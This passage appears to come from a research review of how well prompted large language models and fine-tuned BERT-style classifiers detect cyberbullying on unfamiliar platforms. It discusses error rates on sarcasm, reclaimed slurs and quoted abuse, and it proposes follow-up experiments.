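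That calculation takes its loss figure from a different kind of model and assumes that Claude would perform equally well everywhere. Vajjala and Shimangaud found that the performance of prompted models also varies between languages. These models also apply their own definition of bullying and can misinterpret slang that appeared after their training.

There is little direct evidence. BullyBench comes closest to a direct test, because the fine-tuned models were trained on other chats and Llama received only a few examples. Llama did about as well as the much smaller fine-tuned models, so prompting showed no clear advantage. But the task was to identify roles, and all the models are old.

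In hate speech detection, however, the gains on unfamiliar datasets in *From Specialization to Generalization* suggest that labels from other platforms can help even when the conventions differ. Model size also seems to matter. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger models transferred better when fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on others. A small BERT may therefore be the wrong model to compare with LLMs on a new platform, even if it is the right one on the platform it was trained on.

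No published study seems to have compared a current prompted LLM with a fine-tuned BERT-family model on the same bullying posts from a platform neither was trained for. A researcher could do this without much difficulty by training RoBERTa on the ASKfm, Formspring and Instagram collections together, then comparing it with a prompted model on newly labelled threads from a platform such as Discord. Training a second RoBERTa on a few hundred of the new labels would also show how much of any lost performance a platform could recover with that amount of labelling.

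### Sarcasm, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

Muminovic found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus all struggled with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages. People often recommend LLMs for detecting abuse like this, which a list of swear words would miss. Muminovic gives examples but no error rates for each kind of abuse, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4.1 missed a fifth of the sarcastic insults or most of them.

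GPT-4o's labels for the role-play chats provide some numbers. It missed 116 of 664 harmful messages (17%) and flagged 249 of 1,528 harmless ones (16%). That is about four times the false-positive rate of GPT-4.1 on YouTube comments, perhaps because almost everyone in a bullying chat is angry, including the victim's friends. GPT-4o also had to name the type of abuse:

| Type of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|
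| Insults about relatives | 71.4 |
| Insults about someone's body | 66.0 |
| Threats or blackmail | 63.5 |
| Curses or exclusion | 61.0 |
| Encouraging others to harass | 47.5 |
| Defamation | 11.1 |

The model did best on types with obvious wording and worst on types that depend on what people know or believe about the victim. These scores don't measure how much abuse it missed, since a defamatory message mislabelled as an insult still counts as harmful. The human annotators agreed on defamation no better than chance (a kappa of 0), so no model could have scored well on it.

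Results for implicit hate speech are similar. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* reports macro-F1 scores of 64 and 71 in two cross-dataset tests, and takes them as a sign of the limits of instruction-tuned LLMs. For bullying, researchers could measure recall on implicit and sarcastic comments directly with SCCD, which labels 1,172 of its 9,805 abusive comments as implicit and 1,326 as sarcastic. Those labels came mostly from a language model, however, so people would need to check them first.

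Reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse cause the opposite error. A gay teenager who jokingly uses a slur about himself, or a victim who repeats an insult to report it, may get a warning meant for bullies. No study of cyberbullying seems to have measured how often prompted LLMs make either mistake. The two Polish classifiers in *Baszta* wrongly flagged 33% and 66% of the harmless cases in HateCheck, which include reclaimed slurs and replies that quote hate. However, those were fine-tuned models, and the figures don't separate these two kinds from the other harmless cases.

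The role-play chats record whether each author was a bully, a victim or a supporter, so anyone with GPT-4o's answers could count how many of the 249 false alarms were messages written by victims or their defenders. Two hundred harmless examples each of reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse would be enough to measure an error rate of about 20% to within six percentage points. The examples should include the surrounding conversation, because a repeated insult may look the same whether the writer is reporting it or joining in.
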